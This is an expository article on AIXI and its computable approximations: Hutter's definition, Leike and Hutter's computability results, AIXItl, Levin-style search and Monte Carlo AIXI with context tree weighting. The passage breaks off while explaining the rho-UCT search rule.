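# Computable approximations of AIXI and what limited computation brings back

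## What AIXI computes and what it takes for granted

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal decision-making agent, introduced by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter in 2000. It combines Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the 1960s, with sequential decision theory. Solomonoff's theory predicts data by considering every computable explanation of it and giving simpler ones more weight. Sequential decision theory is the mathematics of choosing actions whose consequences unfold over time. No computer can run AIXI, and it has mainly been used as a standard of comparison. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, treats it as the theoretical upper limit of machine intelligence.

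Researchers have since designed several agents that keep parts of AIXI's definition and fit within finite time and memory. A designer can impose these limits from outside, without the agent knowing about them, or the agent can itself reason about the fact that its calculations are slow, use resources or are unfinished. Imposing limits from outside doesn't give an agent the ability to reason about them, and the reason lies in what AIXI computes.

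### The formula

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) describes an agent and an environment that take turns. In each cycle, the agent outputs an action and the environment returns a percept, consisting of an observation and a numerical reward. The actions and percepts so far make up the history. The agent's task is to maximize its total reward up to some last cycle m. The number of cycles it looks ahead is its horizon.

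Suppose first that the agent has the correct environment model, a rule giving the probability of each percept from the history and the latest action. It can then plan by expectimax, which works backwards from the last cycle. At that cycle, the agent averages each action's reward over the possible percepts, weighted by probability, and picks the action with the highest average. That average is the value of reaching that point. One cycle earlier, the agent adds this value to the immediate reward, averages and maximises again, and so on back to the present.

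AIXI does not have the correct model. In its place Hutter puts a mixture, a weighted average over all programs that could be producing the percepts. Write a₁…aₖ for the actions, e₁…eₖ for the percepts and ℓ(q) for the length of program q in bits. The mixture ξ gives the percepts this probability:

ξ(e₁…eₖ | a₁…aₖ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), over every program q that outputs e₁…eₖ on input a₁…aₖ

The weights 2^(−ℓ(q)) are the universal prior. A program of ℓ bits has weight 2^(−ℓ) because that is the chance that coin flips fed to a universal computer spell it out. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so simple environments start with much more weight than complicated ones. AIXI needs no separate learning rule, because programs that disagree with the history drop out of the sum.

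Putting the mixture into expectimax gives AIXI's action in cycle k:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(eₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)

Here rₖ is the reward contained in percept eₖ, each max runs over actions, and each Σ runs over percepts.

Suppose, for example, that there are only two candidate programs, one 3 bits long and one 5 bits long, and two actions, left and right. Each percept consists only of a reward. Left gives a reward of 4 under both programs. Right gives 2 under the short program and 10 under the long one. The programs' prior weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which become 0.8 and 0.2 when scaled to sum to one.

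With one cycle to go, left is worth 4 and right is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6, so the agent goes left. With two cycles to go, the agent learns nothing by going left first, and the best it can do afterwards is go left again, for a total of 8. If it goes right first, it sees either 2 or 10, and either reward rules out one of the programs. After a 2 it switches to left and ends with 6; after a 10 it stays with right and ends with 20. The average is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 20 = 8.8, which is more than 8, so the agent goes right.

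An agent that had to fix both actions in advance could expect no more than 8. The extra 0.8 arises because the agent picks its second action after seeing the first percept, so the second maximum is inside the first average. AIXI therefore needs no separate bonus for curiosity. Genewein and colleagues explain that exploratory actions become high-reward actions when what they reveal is likely to be useful.

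### A bound that counts experience

The greatest strength of the mixture ξ is how quickly its predictions become accurate. Let μ be the true environment and K(μ) the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. For binary percepts, the expected squared differences between ξ's probabilities for the next percept and the true ones, summed over infinitely many cycles, total at most K(μ) ln 2, up to an additive constant.

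The reason is easiest to see when the environment is deterministic. The probability that ξ gives to the whole true sequence is the product of the probabilities it gives to each correct percept. This product cannot fall below 2^(−K), because the shortest correct program alone contributes that much to the sum. Each poor prediction multiplies the product by a number well below one, so the lower bound limits how many poor predictions ξ can make. Hutter extends the argument to interactive environments by taking the actions as given.

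If the shortest description of an environment is 1,000 bits long, the total error is at most about 693, again ignoring the constant. On average, the squared error therefore exceeds 0.1 in at most about 6,900 cycles, however long the agent runs.

The bound limits the number of interaction cycles but not the computing steps within each cycle. Hutter regards this separation of data efficiency from computing time as one of the theory's key ideas. For instance, the rule for decrypting an RSA message is short, so AIXI needs little experience to learn it, even though running the rule means factoring a very large number.

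The bound also doesn't guarantee high reward, because it covers only the consequences of actions the agent takes. An agent can predict those perfectly without ever trying a better action. Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, note that AIXI explores too little to overcome the bias in its prior, so its reward may not approach the best achievable. AIXI is optimal on average over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior, but this doesn't guarantee that it does well in each of them.

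### Why no computer can run it

The obstacle is the sum over programs. One can run all programs side by side and add 2^(−ℓ(q)) whenever one of them finishes printing the right percepts. The running total never falls, and it approaches the true value. But no general method can tell whether a program that has not yet printed its next percept will ever do so (this is Turing's halting problem), so one never knows how much of the total is missing.

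Leike and Hutter prove by contradiction that no computer program can produce AIXI's actions, even by a cleverer method. Suppose one could. Then there is also a computable environment that runs this program, gives reward 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and gives reward 1 forever once the agent deviates. Because this environment is computable, it has some positive weight w in the mixture. AIXI receives no reward in it and gradually learns to expect none, until the value it expects (on a scale from 0 to 1) falls below w. But deviating has an expected value of at least w, because with weight w it leads to full reward forever. AIXI would therefore deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program produces AIXI's actions.

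A quantity is limit computable if some program produces a series of provisional answers that converges to the right one, even though nobody can tell when it has got there. In his early text, Hutter assumed a finite horizon throughout and held that AIXI's action is "still approximable" in this sense. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) concludes instead that AIXI is not limit computable, although slightly suboptimal versions of it are.

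The trouble comes partly from ties. If one action is strictly better than the rest, improving estimates of the values will eventually single it out, but if two actions are tied for best, their estimates may swap places forever and the provisional answer never settles. An ε-optimal agent avoids this because it only has to guarantee a value within some small margin ε of the optimum, so it can stop comparing once its estimates are close enough. The margin may even shrink over time at any computable rate, so Leike and Hutter do not consider it much of a sacrifice.

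The other source of trouble is the definition of value over an infinite horizon, where later rewards count for less so that the total stays finite. Some programs in the mixture stop producing percepts, as if the world had ended. Hutter's original, iterative definition takes the limit of ever longer futures, and in effect counts only rewards in futures that never end. The recursive definition counts each reward as it arrives, whatever happens afterwards. The two definitions can rank actions in opposite orders. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then ends the world, while another gives a tiny reward and the world continues forever with no further reward. The iterative definition ranks the second action higher, although the first has the higher expected reward.

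The table lists what Leike and Hutter proved for each combination. A "level" is a step in a standard ranking of uncomputable problems, in which each level has access to answers to the halting problem of the level below.

| Value and horizon | Exactly optimal AIXI | ε-optimal AIXI |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative, finite | At most one level above limit computable | Limit computable |
| Iterative, infinite with discounting | At most two levels above; for some universal machines, provably not limit computable | At most one level above; for some universal machines, provably not limit computable |
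| Recursive, finite or infinite | At most one level above limit computable | Limit computable |

Their general statement that AIXI is not limit computable is therefore best supported for iterative value with an infinite horizon. In the other cases, the lower bounds they prove for AIXI itself rule out an ordinary algorithm that computes it, but not one that converges to it. The stronger hardness results in those cases are for an agent in a specially constructed environment. Hutter's claim about finite horizons therefore holds wherever one action is strictly best, but is not guaranteed to hold when actions tie exactly. The 2017 paper restates everything with recursive value, which it calls arguably the correct definition.

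None of this yields a usable agent, because the convergence is extremely slow, as Hutter observed, and a provisional answer of unknown quality is a poor basis for action.

### Two free goods

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, describes the setting as a dualistic model. The agent affects the world only through its actions, and the world affects the agent only through percepts. Hutter draws agent and environment as two computers that share their input and output tapes but have private working memory. Leike points out that this is accurate for a program playing chess, Go or a video game. A robot's processor, however, is a physical object in its environment, and agents that are part of their world need a different model.

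Within the dualistic model, AIXI takes two things for granted. The first is that every consequence of every hypothesis is available at once. In the toy case above, a reward of 2 eliminated the long program immediately, and the formula would be the same if it took a month to calculate what that program predicts. A real agent would spend that month in logical uncertainty, unsure of something that already follows from what it knows. AIXI is never in that state, because it assigns probabilities only to which program is running, not to what a given program will output.

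The other assumption is that thinking uses no time or other resources. The environment does not change until the agent outputs its action, whether computing that action took one step or a trillion. The number of steps affects neither the agent's rewards nor its observations. Even if the observations included a clock, the agent's own calculations would not advance it.

AIXI therefore has no resource limit to reason about, and any runnable approximation must introduce one. Both halves of the formula need replacing. The learning half, the sum over programs, makes AIXI uncomputable. Leike and Hutter show that ε-optimal behaviour is computable if the agent already knows the true environment, provided that the environment is computable and never ends and the discount is computable. Even then, planning takes far too much computation. With two actions and two possible percepts per cycle, looking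 20 cycles ahead means weighing 4²⁰ futures, about a trillion. Learning more efficiently does not shrink this tree, so planning needs its own approximation, which in turn needs a model to search in.

### Why start from something impossible?

The standard defence of such definitions is that if nobody can say how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power, nobody can solve it with less. The usual example is computer chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon published a paper describing how to play perfectly by searching the tree of all legal continuations to the end, which is possible in principle because the drawing rules keep every game finite. No machine could do this, so Shannon proposed substitutes that needed less computation, such as searching a few moves deep and scoring the resulting positions by counting pieces. It took 47 years and several new ideas before Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov,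 but the exhaustive search had already shown that a mechanical procedure could in principle play chess. Edgar Allan Poe, writing in 1836 without that idea, had argued that no arrangement of gears could play the game at all.

Hutter similarly argues that unlimited computation would make chess trivial but not driving a car, because no one has stated exactly what the driving problem is. AIXI is meant to state the problem of artificial intelligence exactly, and Hutter argues that it reduces that problem to computational questions, though difficult ones. Leike and Hutter also think an ideal is useless if no ordinary computer can approach it, which is why they care whether some version of AIXI is limit computable.

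A known pitfall of this method is that assuming unlimited computation may remove the difficulty one wanted to study. For example, an agent with enough computing power can decide whether to trust a successor it designs by simulating it exactly. This doesn't solve the original problem, which was how to trust something one cannot fully predict, because the agent must be bigger than its successor to run the simulation.

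This objection to AIXI is fair when the subject is limited computation itself. AIXI does include the hard part of learning from experience, since the agent does not know which world it is in, and the prediction bound measures the error this ignorance causes. But it leaves out the problem of how to use limited computation. Even in chess, a program playing in a tournament has to divide its time among its moves, and Shannon's exhaustive search gives no guidance on how to do this because it assumes unlimited computation.

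## AIXItl: running every short program and trusting only proved claims

The most direct way to make AIXI computable is to shorten its list of environments, and Hutter tried this first. He kept only the environment models that are at most l bits long and need at most t computing steps to produce a probability:

ξₜₗ(e₁…eₖ | a₁…aₖ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(ρ)) · ρ(e₁…eₖ | a₁…aₖ), over every model ρ of length at most l and computing time at most t

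This time-limited mixture sums over roughly 2^l programs, none of which can run forever, so a computer can calculate it. As l and t grow, it converges to AIXI's mixture. Many standard problems fit within the limits, including much of sequence prediction and classification. Others may not, because the behavior of an opponent in a strategic game or the chemistry of biological molecules can be very hard to calculate.

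With this mixture in place of ξ, expectimax becomes a finite calculation. Hutter's agent doesn't need to know the environment, and it is guaranteed to take about 2^l times as long as a planner that knows the true model from the start. Both must examine every sequence of actions and percepts up to the horizon. The planner spends about t steps on each sequence, while Hutter's agent evaluates each one under all 2^l models.

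Hutter nevertheless called this agent practically useless, because the guarantee only compares it with brute-force planners. A chess position has about 30 legal moves, so looking ten half-moves ahead by brute force means examining about 6 × 10^14 lines of play. Strong chess programs examine a small fraction of these, dropping unpromising moves, scoring positions by rules of thumb and storing the results of earlier searches. A player that does none of this plays poorly at any reasonable speed, and a guarantee of matching only poor players doesn't justify multiplying the computation time by 2^l. The time-limited agent also starts every cycle from scratch, and Hutter doubted that any AI system of practical interest works that way.

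### Candidates that rate themselves

AIXItl instead applies the limits to complete agents, which are programs of at most l bits that read the history and choose an action within t steps per cycle. A candidate can use any method that fits these limits, such as tree search, a table of memorised openings or a set of learned rules, and it keeps its working memory from one cycle to the next. AIXItl runs all the candidates and follows the one with the best action, though recognising that candidate is hard. Hutter compares this approach to the old image of typing monkeys, one of which eventually writes Shakespeare.

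Ideally, AIXItl would rank each candidate p by V(p), the total future reward that AIXI's mixture ξ predicts for an agent following p. But V(p) is uncomputable, for the same reason that AIXI is. Hutter instead has each candidate print a number w next to its action, as a claim about its V. AIXItl then follows the candidate with the highest claim.

On its own this would be hopeless, since a worthless program could win by printing an enormous number. Hutter therefore defines a predicate VA(p), short for "valid approximation":

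VA(p) is true if and only if wₖ ≤ Vₖ(p) in every cycle k and after every possible history.

AIXItl admits a candidate program p only if some fixed formal system can prove VA(p), the statement that p's claims are never too high, though they may be too low, on every possible history. The proof must cover every history because AIXItl may follow different candidates in different cycles, so a candidate's claims must stay valid even when other programs chose the earlier actions.

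It may seem odd that anyone could prove something about a quantity that no computer can calculate. But VA(p) only needs a lower bound, and the running total that approaches ξ from below supplies one, if one multiplies each program's weight by the future reward it yields. Rewards are never negative, so this total also rises towards the true value and is a safe claim whenever one stops. Hutter uses this to show that there are programs with provable VA(p) whose claims come as close as one likes to the best achievable value, given enough time. (He leaves out the usual scaling of the weights to sum to one. This does not change the ranking of the candidates, and a scaled value would no longer rise steadily.)

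Take again the two environments with weights 1/8 and 1/32, where going left always gives 4, while going right gives 2 in the first environment and 10 in the second. Over two cycles, always going left was worth 8, and going right first and then reacting was worth 8.8. Without the scaling, these values are 1.25 and 1.375. Now suppose that there are three programs:

- Program A always goes left and prints a claim of 1.25.
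- Program B goes right first and then reacts. In its t steps it can only work out what happens in the first environment, so it prints 0.75.
- Program C prints 2.

C is not a valid approximation, because no behaviour is worth more than 1.375. A and B are both valid. If both have short enough proofs, AIXItl follows A, although B is the better agent.

The proofs also give AIXItl an advantage over the time-limited mixture, which drops any model that exceeds t steps. Some of these slow programs are short, so they have a large weight in V. A candidate in AIXItl can still count the reward from such an environment without running the slow program if the candidate contains a mathematical shortcut, for instance a longer but faster program that provably gives the same output.

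### The nine steps

Besides t and l, the algorithm has a third limit, l_P, the maximum proof length in bits. The steps below follow Hutter's numbering.

1. Write down every string of l_P bits and read each one as a proof. Keep the strings that correctly prove VA(p) for some program p, and collect these programs.
2. Discard every program longer than l.
3. Add a timer to each remaining program. If it has not printed a claim and an action within t steps of a cycle, stop it, set its claim to 0 and give it an arbitrary action.
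4. Start the first cycle.
5. Run every program on the history so far, continuing from where it stopped in the previous cycle.
6. Select the program with the highest claim.
7. Output that program's action.
8. Receive the next percept from the environment.
9. Go to the next cycle and return to step 5.

AIXItl searches for proofs only once, before it has seen anything. After that, it runs the surviving programs, compares one number from each and copies the action of the program with the highest number, doing no reasoning of its own about the environment.

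### What the theorem guarantees, and what it costs

Hutter's optimality theorem uses an order relation based on these claims. A program p is "effectively more or equally intelligent" than p′ if p's claim is at least as high as that of p′ in every cycle and after every history. The order is only partial, because in many pairs of programs each one's claim is higher than the other's in some situations.

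By the theorem, AIXItl ranks at least as high as every program p that is at most l bits long, takes at most t steps per cycle, and has a proof of VA(p) of at most l_P bits. This follows because every such p is among the candidates and AIXItl always adopts the highest claim among them, so its claim is never below p's.

AIXItl is a very short program, since it contains only a fixed part and the three limits, but it takes a long time to run. The setup takes about l_P² · 2^(l_P) steps, because there are 2^(l_P) strings to examine and checking each one takes about l_P² steps. (Each line of a proof must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines, and the checker has to look back through the proof to find them.) Each cycle then takes up to about t · 2^l steps.

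Suppose l = 100 and t = 10^9. There are about 10^30 strings of 100 bits, so a single cycle can take about 10^39 steps. A machine that performs 10^18 steps a second would need about 10^21 seconds, or 40 trillion years, which is roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe. Each additional bit doubles the time, and 100 bits is only enough for about twelve characters of text.

The setup takes far longer, about 10^307 steps for l_P = 1,000, or 10^289 seconds on the same machine. A 1,000-bit proof is only about 125 characters long, and it has to contain the statement VA(p), which contains the program p. So in practice l_P must be much larger than l.

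In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, Hutter (2000) hoped that a direct implementation of AIXItl might work in toy environments such as the prisoner's dilemma. He expected that removing the factor 2^l without giving up universality would be very difficult, and suggested heuristic search and better theorem provers as partial remedies. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) described AIXItl as "still computationally intractable" and put his hopes in other approximations.

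In AIXItl, t and l limit the agent programs. Katayama (2018), in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, takes them as limits on environment programs and proposes an agent called UCAI that needs neither. UCAI writes its environment models in programming languages in which every program finishes, so it doesn't need a timer. It calculates the value of each action digit by digit and stops as soon as it can tell which action is best, usually before the longer models make any difference. To avoid ties, it changes the prior weights by tiny random amounts. This approach avoids the halting problem and improves on the time-limited mixture. But UCAI still plans by expectimax over its models, so Hutter's objection about brute-force chess players also applies to it. Although Katayama's title names AIXItl, the comparison is in effect with the agent that Hutter had rejected.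 Katayama's theorems don't show that UCAI would do better than a clever 100-bit agent, let alone the best one.

### Is it the best agent within its limits?

Hutter concludes that AIXItl is "effectively more intelligent" than any other agent with time limit t and length limit l. But AIXItl itself exceeds that time limit, using up to t · 2^l steps per cycle. Hutter also considered an agent that needs only t steps per cycle and is at least as intelligent as every other agent that needs t steps. He wrote that building such an agent would be the final goal of AI, but it may not exist. An agent designed to make good use of t · 2^l steps could be much better than AIXItl, which uses almost all of them to run bad programs.

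The word "effectively" is a larger qualification, because the theorem ranks agents by their claims. Any program can be made to satisfy VA(p) by having it print a claim of 0 in every cycle. It then passes the filter once l and l_P are large enough, but a claim of 0 does not help it get selected, however good its actions are. A good agent among the candidates therefore helps only if it also makes high claims and there is a proof that these claims are never too high.

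One limitation of the algorithm, according to Hutter, is that some programs may find good actions quickly but take unreasonably long to justify them. He doubts that finding a good action can be completely separate from justifying it above a certain level of complexity, but he admits that the justification might not translate into a usable bound on V.

Modern chess programs suggest that this last worry was the right one. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) mentions a transformer (the type of neural network behind today's language models) that learned the values a chess engine's search assigns to moves, and that can play strongly without any search during the game. Such a network's value estimates are a kind of justification for its moves. But they are good on average, and VA(p) is true only if they are never too high in any position. A single overestimate, even after a history that would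 never occur in practice, makes VA(p) false. The network could subtract a safety margin from its estimates, but proving that the margin is always sufficient would be just as hard.

This also weakens Hutter's remark that if some machine outperforms human intelligence, AIXItl with suitable limits will do so too, apart from a very large constant factor in time. The theorem supports the remark only if that machine can prove good lower bounds on its own expected reward. People can't prove such bounds for their own decisions, and there is no obvious reason a machine that outperforms them should be able to.

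Other programs fail because VA(p) is true but has no proof, or has only proofs longer than l_P. Raising l_P helps only in the second case. Hutter's construction allows a partial workaround. In each cycle, a candidate can try to establish a bound for the present situation and print 0 if it fails. One can then prove VA(p) from the program's construction alone, without knowing in advance which bounds it will find. But the search for bounds must fit into the t steps of each cycle, leaving fewer steps to search for a good action.

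Switching between candidates can also cause problems for AIXItl. Hutter points out that one program may steer the environment into a situation that only it knows how to handle, and another program may then take over. In chess, for example, it is usually hard to continue someone else's game, but replacing the player between games does no harm. He expects few problems in environments that divide into separate episodes.

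The trouble can be worse than his chess example suggests, because a candidate's claims need not be consistent over time. Suppose, ignoring the weights, that program A gives up reward in this cycle to collect 10 in the next, and correctly claims 10. Program B can collect 1 in the next cycle whatever happens now, and claims 1. AIXItl follows A. In the next cycle, A still finds the right action but has no time left to establish its value, so it prints 0, which is a valid claim. B's claim of 1 is now the highest, so AIXItl switches to B and collects 1, although following A throughout would have given 10. This happens even though every claim was valid and the theorem held in both cycles.

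This problem disappears in the limit. Let V* be the highest value that any behaviour can achieve from the current history on. The claim w that AIXItl follows is at most the true value of the program that made it, so a value of at least w is still achievable after that program's action. AIXItl can therefore lose at most V* − w in any one cycle. With a finite horizon, as t, l and l_P grow, the highest claim approaches V* in every cycle and the loss shrinks towards zero.

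Hutter expected AIXItl to converge to AIXI "in some sense", and it does in the sense that its value becomes near-optimal. However, its actions are not guaranteed to settle on AIXI's. They are computable for any given limits, so if they always settled on AIXI's actions as the limits grew, AIXI would be limit computable. Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI is sometimes not limit computable when the horizon is infinite and value is defined iteratively.

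Hutter also lists the setup time as a limitation. The total time for k cycles grows in proportion to k, and the setup adds a constant whose share of the total shrinks as k grows. With the numbers above, however, the agent would have to run for about 10^268 cycles before the cycles took as long as the setup. Hutter concedes that this limits the practical significance of the time bound. His example is again the encrypted RSA message, which AIXI could decrypt after little experience. In theory, a long enough setup would let AIXItl find the prime factors once and for all, but no practical setup would be long enough.

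### Moving the factor into a constant

For a different class of problems, Hutter removed the factor 2^l. The background is Levin search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973 for problems whose answers are easy to check, such as factoring a number. It runs all programs in parallel, gives a program of ℓ bits a share 2^(−ℓ) of the computing time, and stops when one prints an answer that passes the check. If a 20-bit program solves the problem, Levin search takes at most about a million times as long as running that program and checking its output. This factor, 2^20, is the same kind as the 2^l in AIXItl.

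Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, replaces this factor with 5. His algorithm, M, starts from a program or formal specification p* that defines the correct answer for each input x. Let p be any program that provably gives the same answers as p*, and let t_p(x) be a provable bound on its running time. Then

time of M on x ≤ 5 · t_p(x) + d_p · (time to compute the bound t_p(x)) + c_p

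where d_p and c_p depend on p but not on x. Nobody needs to know p in advance. Take the multiplication of two n × n matrices, for which the schoolbook method needs about 2n³ operations. If there is a method that needs only some multiple of n² log n, and a proof of this exists, M will match it up to the factor 5 and the other two terms, even if no mathematician has ever thought of it.

M does three things at the same time. It spends 10% of its time going through all proofs, and whenever one shows that a program is equivalent to p* and has a certain time bound, M adds the program and its bound to a list. It spends another 10% computing these bounds for the input x. It spends the remaining 80% running the program with the lowest bound found so far, first for one step, then for two, four, eight and so on, switching to a better program if one has been found. *A Variation of Levin Search for All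 Well-Defined Problems* (2017) describes the main idea as searching the space of proofs rather than the space of programs.

The exponential computation is now in the constants. The constant c_p grows as 2 to the power of the length of the proof, and d_p as 2 to the power of the combined length of the program and its time bound. If the shortest proof has 1,000 bits, c_p is about 10^309 steps by Hutter's formula, roughly as many as AIXItl's setup takes. M can store its proofs and do this computation only once when it solves the same problem for many inputs. Hutter presents the result partly as a warning against bounds that hide their constants. In defence of the approach, he notes that people have applied Levin search successfully to some hard learning problems despite its large factor.

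AIXItl can't use the same trick. The programs on M's list all give the same answer, so M only has to find the fastest one and run it. The candidates in AIXItl choose different actions, and the only way to find out which has the highest claim in this cycle is to run them all. The definition of AIXI is precise enough to serve as M's p*, but no program computes AIXI's actions, so M would search for a proof forever. One could instead give M the program AIXItl, and M would then imitate the fastest program that provably chooses the same actions. It is unknown whether any such program is much faster than AIXItl, and the theorem gives no reason to expect one.

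### Where the limits sit

The designer chooses t, l and l_P, and AIXItl does not reason about them. The timer stops a program after t steps, whatever it is calculating. The proofs in the setup concern V, which is defined by AIXI's mixture, and that mixture does not count computation time against reward. Two candidates with the same proved bound on future reward therefore rank equally, even if one needed ten steps and the other a billion. AIXItl also can't adjust how much it computes for each decision. It runs every candidate even when they all recommend the same action, and it can't spend longer on a decision that is both difficult and important.

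The candidates are a partial exception. A candidate can be any program within the limits, so it may contain a rule for dividing its t steps between looking for a good action and establishing a high claim. In an easy cycle it may use spare steps to work ahead and store the results. AIXItl favours such programs to the extent that good time management leads to higher claims. But a candidate can manage only its own t steps. It can't make AIXItl answer sooner, give spare steps to a more promising candidate or stop the hopeless ones.

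Sunehag similarly distinguishes bounding an agent's policies, as Hutter does, from studying agents that choose their computations. An agent that chooses its computations must decide what to calculate and which results to keep, and those decisions use the same computational budget as the rest of its work. AIXItl's designer has made them in advance by having it run every candidate program for up to t steps in each cycle.

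## Monte Carlo AIXI: a restricted model class and a sampled search

AIXItl considers every short program and could need trillions of years to choose one action. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng, Hutter and colleagues, 2010) describes an agent, MC-AIXI, that considers a far narrower set of environments but chooses an action within seconds on an ordinary workstation. The paper presents MC-AIXI as the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI.

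MC-AIXI keeps the outline of AIXI's formula, a mixture of environment models inside an expectimax calculation, but replaces both parts. It replaces the sum over programs with context tree weighting (CTW), a prediction method that Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published in 1995. It replaces the exact calculation over all futures with ρUCT, a search that samples possible futures from the CTW mixture.

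### Predicting the next bit

MC-AIXI encodes its history as a string of bits and predicts each new bit from the most recent ones. Each of its models is a prediction suffix tree. The agent starts at the root and reads the history backwards, taking one branch for a 1 and the other for a 0, until it reaches a leaf, which holds the probability that the next bit is 1.

Suppose a tree has three leaves, for histories that end in 1, 10 and 00. The history 1110 ends in 10, so the prediction comes from the second leaf. If the number at that leaf is 0.3, the next bit is predicted to be 1 with probability 0.3. This tree looks two bits back after a 0 but only one after a 1, and in general a tree can look further back after some histories than after others.

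The agent learns the numbers at the leaves by counting. If a zeros and b ones have followed a leaf's context so far, the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) estimator gives the next bit this probability of being 1:

(b + ½) / (a + b + 1)

A new leaf therefore assigns probability 1/2 to the next bit being 1. After a single zero this probability falls to 1/4, and after ten zeros to 1/22. The estimate never reaches 0 or 1, so neither value of the next bit is ever ruled out. The KT probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities assigned to each bit in turn, which for the string 01 is 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8.

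CTW uses every tree up to a maximum depth D. Each tree M has a prior weight of 2^(−Γ(M)), where Γ(M) is the length of a code that describes the tree's shape. The code contains one bit for every node that branches and one for every leaf above depth D. Leaves at depth D need no bit because they cannot branch. Like AIXI's universal prior, this gives simple models more weight, but here a simple model is one with few branches rather than a short program.

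There are 5 trees of depth at most 2, 26 of depth at most 3 and 458,330 of depth at most 5. For depth 10 the number has 182 digits, and MC-AIXI used depths of up to 96, so averaging over the trees one by one is infeasible.

### One recursion for all the trees

The way around this is that every tree of depth at most D is a pruned version of the same full tree. CTW stores only this full tree, called the context tree, and keeps counts of zeros and ones at every node, including the inner ones. Write KT(n) for the KT probability of the bits recorded at node n, and n0 and n1 for the two nodes below it, which look one bit further back. The weighted probability P(n) equals KT(n) at depth D. At every other node it is

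P(n) = ½ · KT(n) + ½ · P(n0) · P(n1)

The first term covers all trees that stop at n, and the second covers those that branch there. P(n0) and P(n1) are sums over smaller trees, so their product expands into one term for each pair of subtrees, one from each side. The formula therefore includes every combination without listing them. At the root, P is exactly the mixture's probability for the whole string.

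Each new bit changes the counts only along one path from the root to depth D, so the agent updates D + 1 nodes. The time per bit is therefore proportional to D, even though the number of trees grows doubly exponentially with D. The average over these trees is exact, with no sampling error.

Veness and colleagues show how the agent records bits, using a context tree of depth 2 and the history 1001. The first two bits serve only as context. The third bit, 0, follows 10, so the agent records it at the root and at the nodes for "ends in 0" and "ends in 10". The fourth bit, 1, follows 00, so the agent records it at the root and at the nodes for "ends in 0" and "ends in 00".

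| History so far | Bits recorded | KT probability | Weighted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends in 10 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Ends in 00 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Ends in 0 | 01 | 1/8 | ½ · 1/8 + ½ · 1/2 · 1/2 = 3/16 |
| Ends in 1 | none | 1 | 1 |
| Anything (root) | 01 | 1/8 | ½ · 1/8 + ½ · 3/16 · 1 = 5/32 |

The root's weighted probability is 5/32. It was 1/2 before the fourth bit arrived, so the predicted chance that this bit would be a 1 was (5/32) / (1/2) = 5/16.

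With only five trees, we can check this directly. Three of them don't distinguish 10 from 00. Together they have weight 3/4 and predict a 1 with probability 1/4, because the only bit that has followed a 0 so far was another 0. The other two trees do distinguish them. Together they have weight 1/4 and predict a 1 with probability 1/2, because they have no data yet for the context 00. The mixture therefore predicts a 1 with probability 3/4 × 1/4 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 5/16. When the fourth bit turns out to be 1, Bayes' rule raises the weight of these two trees from 1/4 to 2/5, which shifts the mixture slightly towards looking further back.

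### From bits to percepts

An agent has to predict its percepts but not its actions, which it chooses. Action-conditional CTW therefore uses the bits of an action as context for later predictions but doesn't add them to its counts. The result is a mixture environment model that can replace AIXI's ξ.

A single context tree also doesn't distinguish between the parts of a percept it predicts. The same recent bits may come before an observation bit at one point and a reward bit at another, and the tree would add both to the same counts. MC-AIXI therefore uses a factored version, FAC-CTW, with a separate context tree for each bit of the percept. The tree for the i-th bit uses the previous D + i − 1 bits as context, so every tree's context covers the same stretch of earlier history plus the bits of the current percept that the agent has already predicted. In the largest test problem, a version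 of Pacman, each percept had 24 bits, so the agent kept 24 context trees.

The computation needed to process a percept is proportional to D and to the number of bits in the percept, and it does not grow as the history gets longer. Veness and colleagues therefore considered it reasonable to run the agent for millions of cycles.

MC-AIXI's predictions become accurate in any environment that is stationary and n-Markov, if D is large enough. An environment is n-Markov if the probabilities for the next percept depend only on the last n cycles and the current action, and it is stationary if this dependence never changes. The total expected squared error then grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the number of cycles, so the average error per cycle shrinks towards zero. AIXI's guarantee is stronger, since its total error stays below a fixed number. The logarithm appears in MC-AIXI's bound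 because MC-AIXI has to estimate a probability at each leaf from counts, and these estimates keep improving without becoming exact.

### Sampling the future

Even with this fast mixture, exact expectimax is infeasible. In the Pacman problem there are 4 actions and 65,536 possible observations in each cycle, so looking four cycles ahead means considering about 5 × 10^21 futures, even without counting the different rewards. ρUCT instead samples a few hundred or a few thousand futures and spends most of them on actions that look promising. It adapts UCT, an algorithm published by Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári in 2006 that became popular in Go programs.

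The search builds a tree of possible futures in memory, starting from the current history. Each simulation has four steps:

1. Starting at the root, choose an action by the rule below and sample a percept from the mixture. Repeat this until the simulation reaches a history that is new to the tree.
2. Add this history to the tree.
3. Continue up to the horizon with random actions, again sampling each percept from the mixture. This is the rollout.
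4. Add up the rewards and use them to update the average reward at every node on the path.

When the time is up, the agent takes the action with the highest average. It can stop after any number of simulations, because it always has a current best action.

In step 1, the search first tries every action once. After that it chooses the action a with the highest upper confidence bound:

(average total reward after a) / (m · reward range) + C · √(ln T / Tₐ)

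Here m is the number of cycles left before the horizon, T is the number of times the search has visited this node, and Tₐ is the number of times it has chosen action a there. The first term favours actions that have done well. The second is a bonus for actions the search has rarely tried, and the constant C sets its size.

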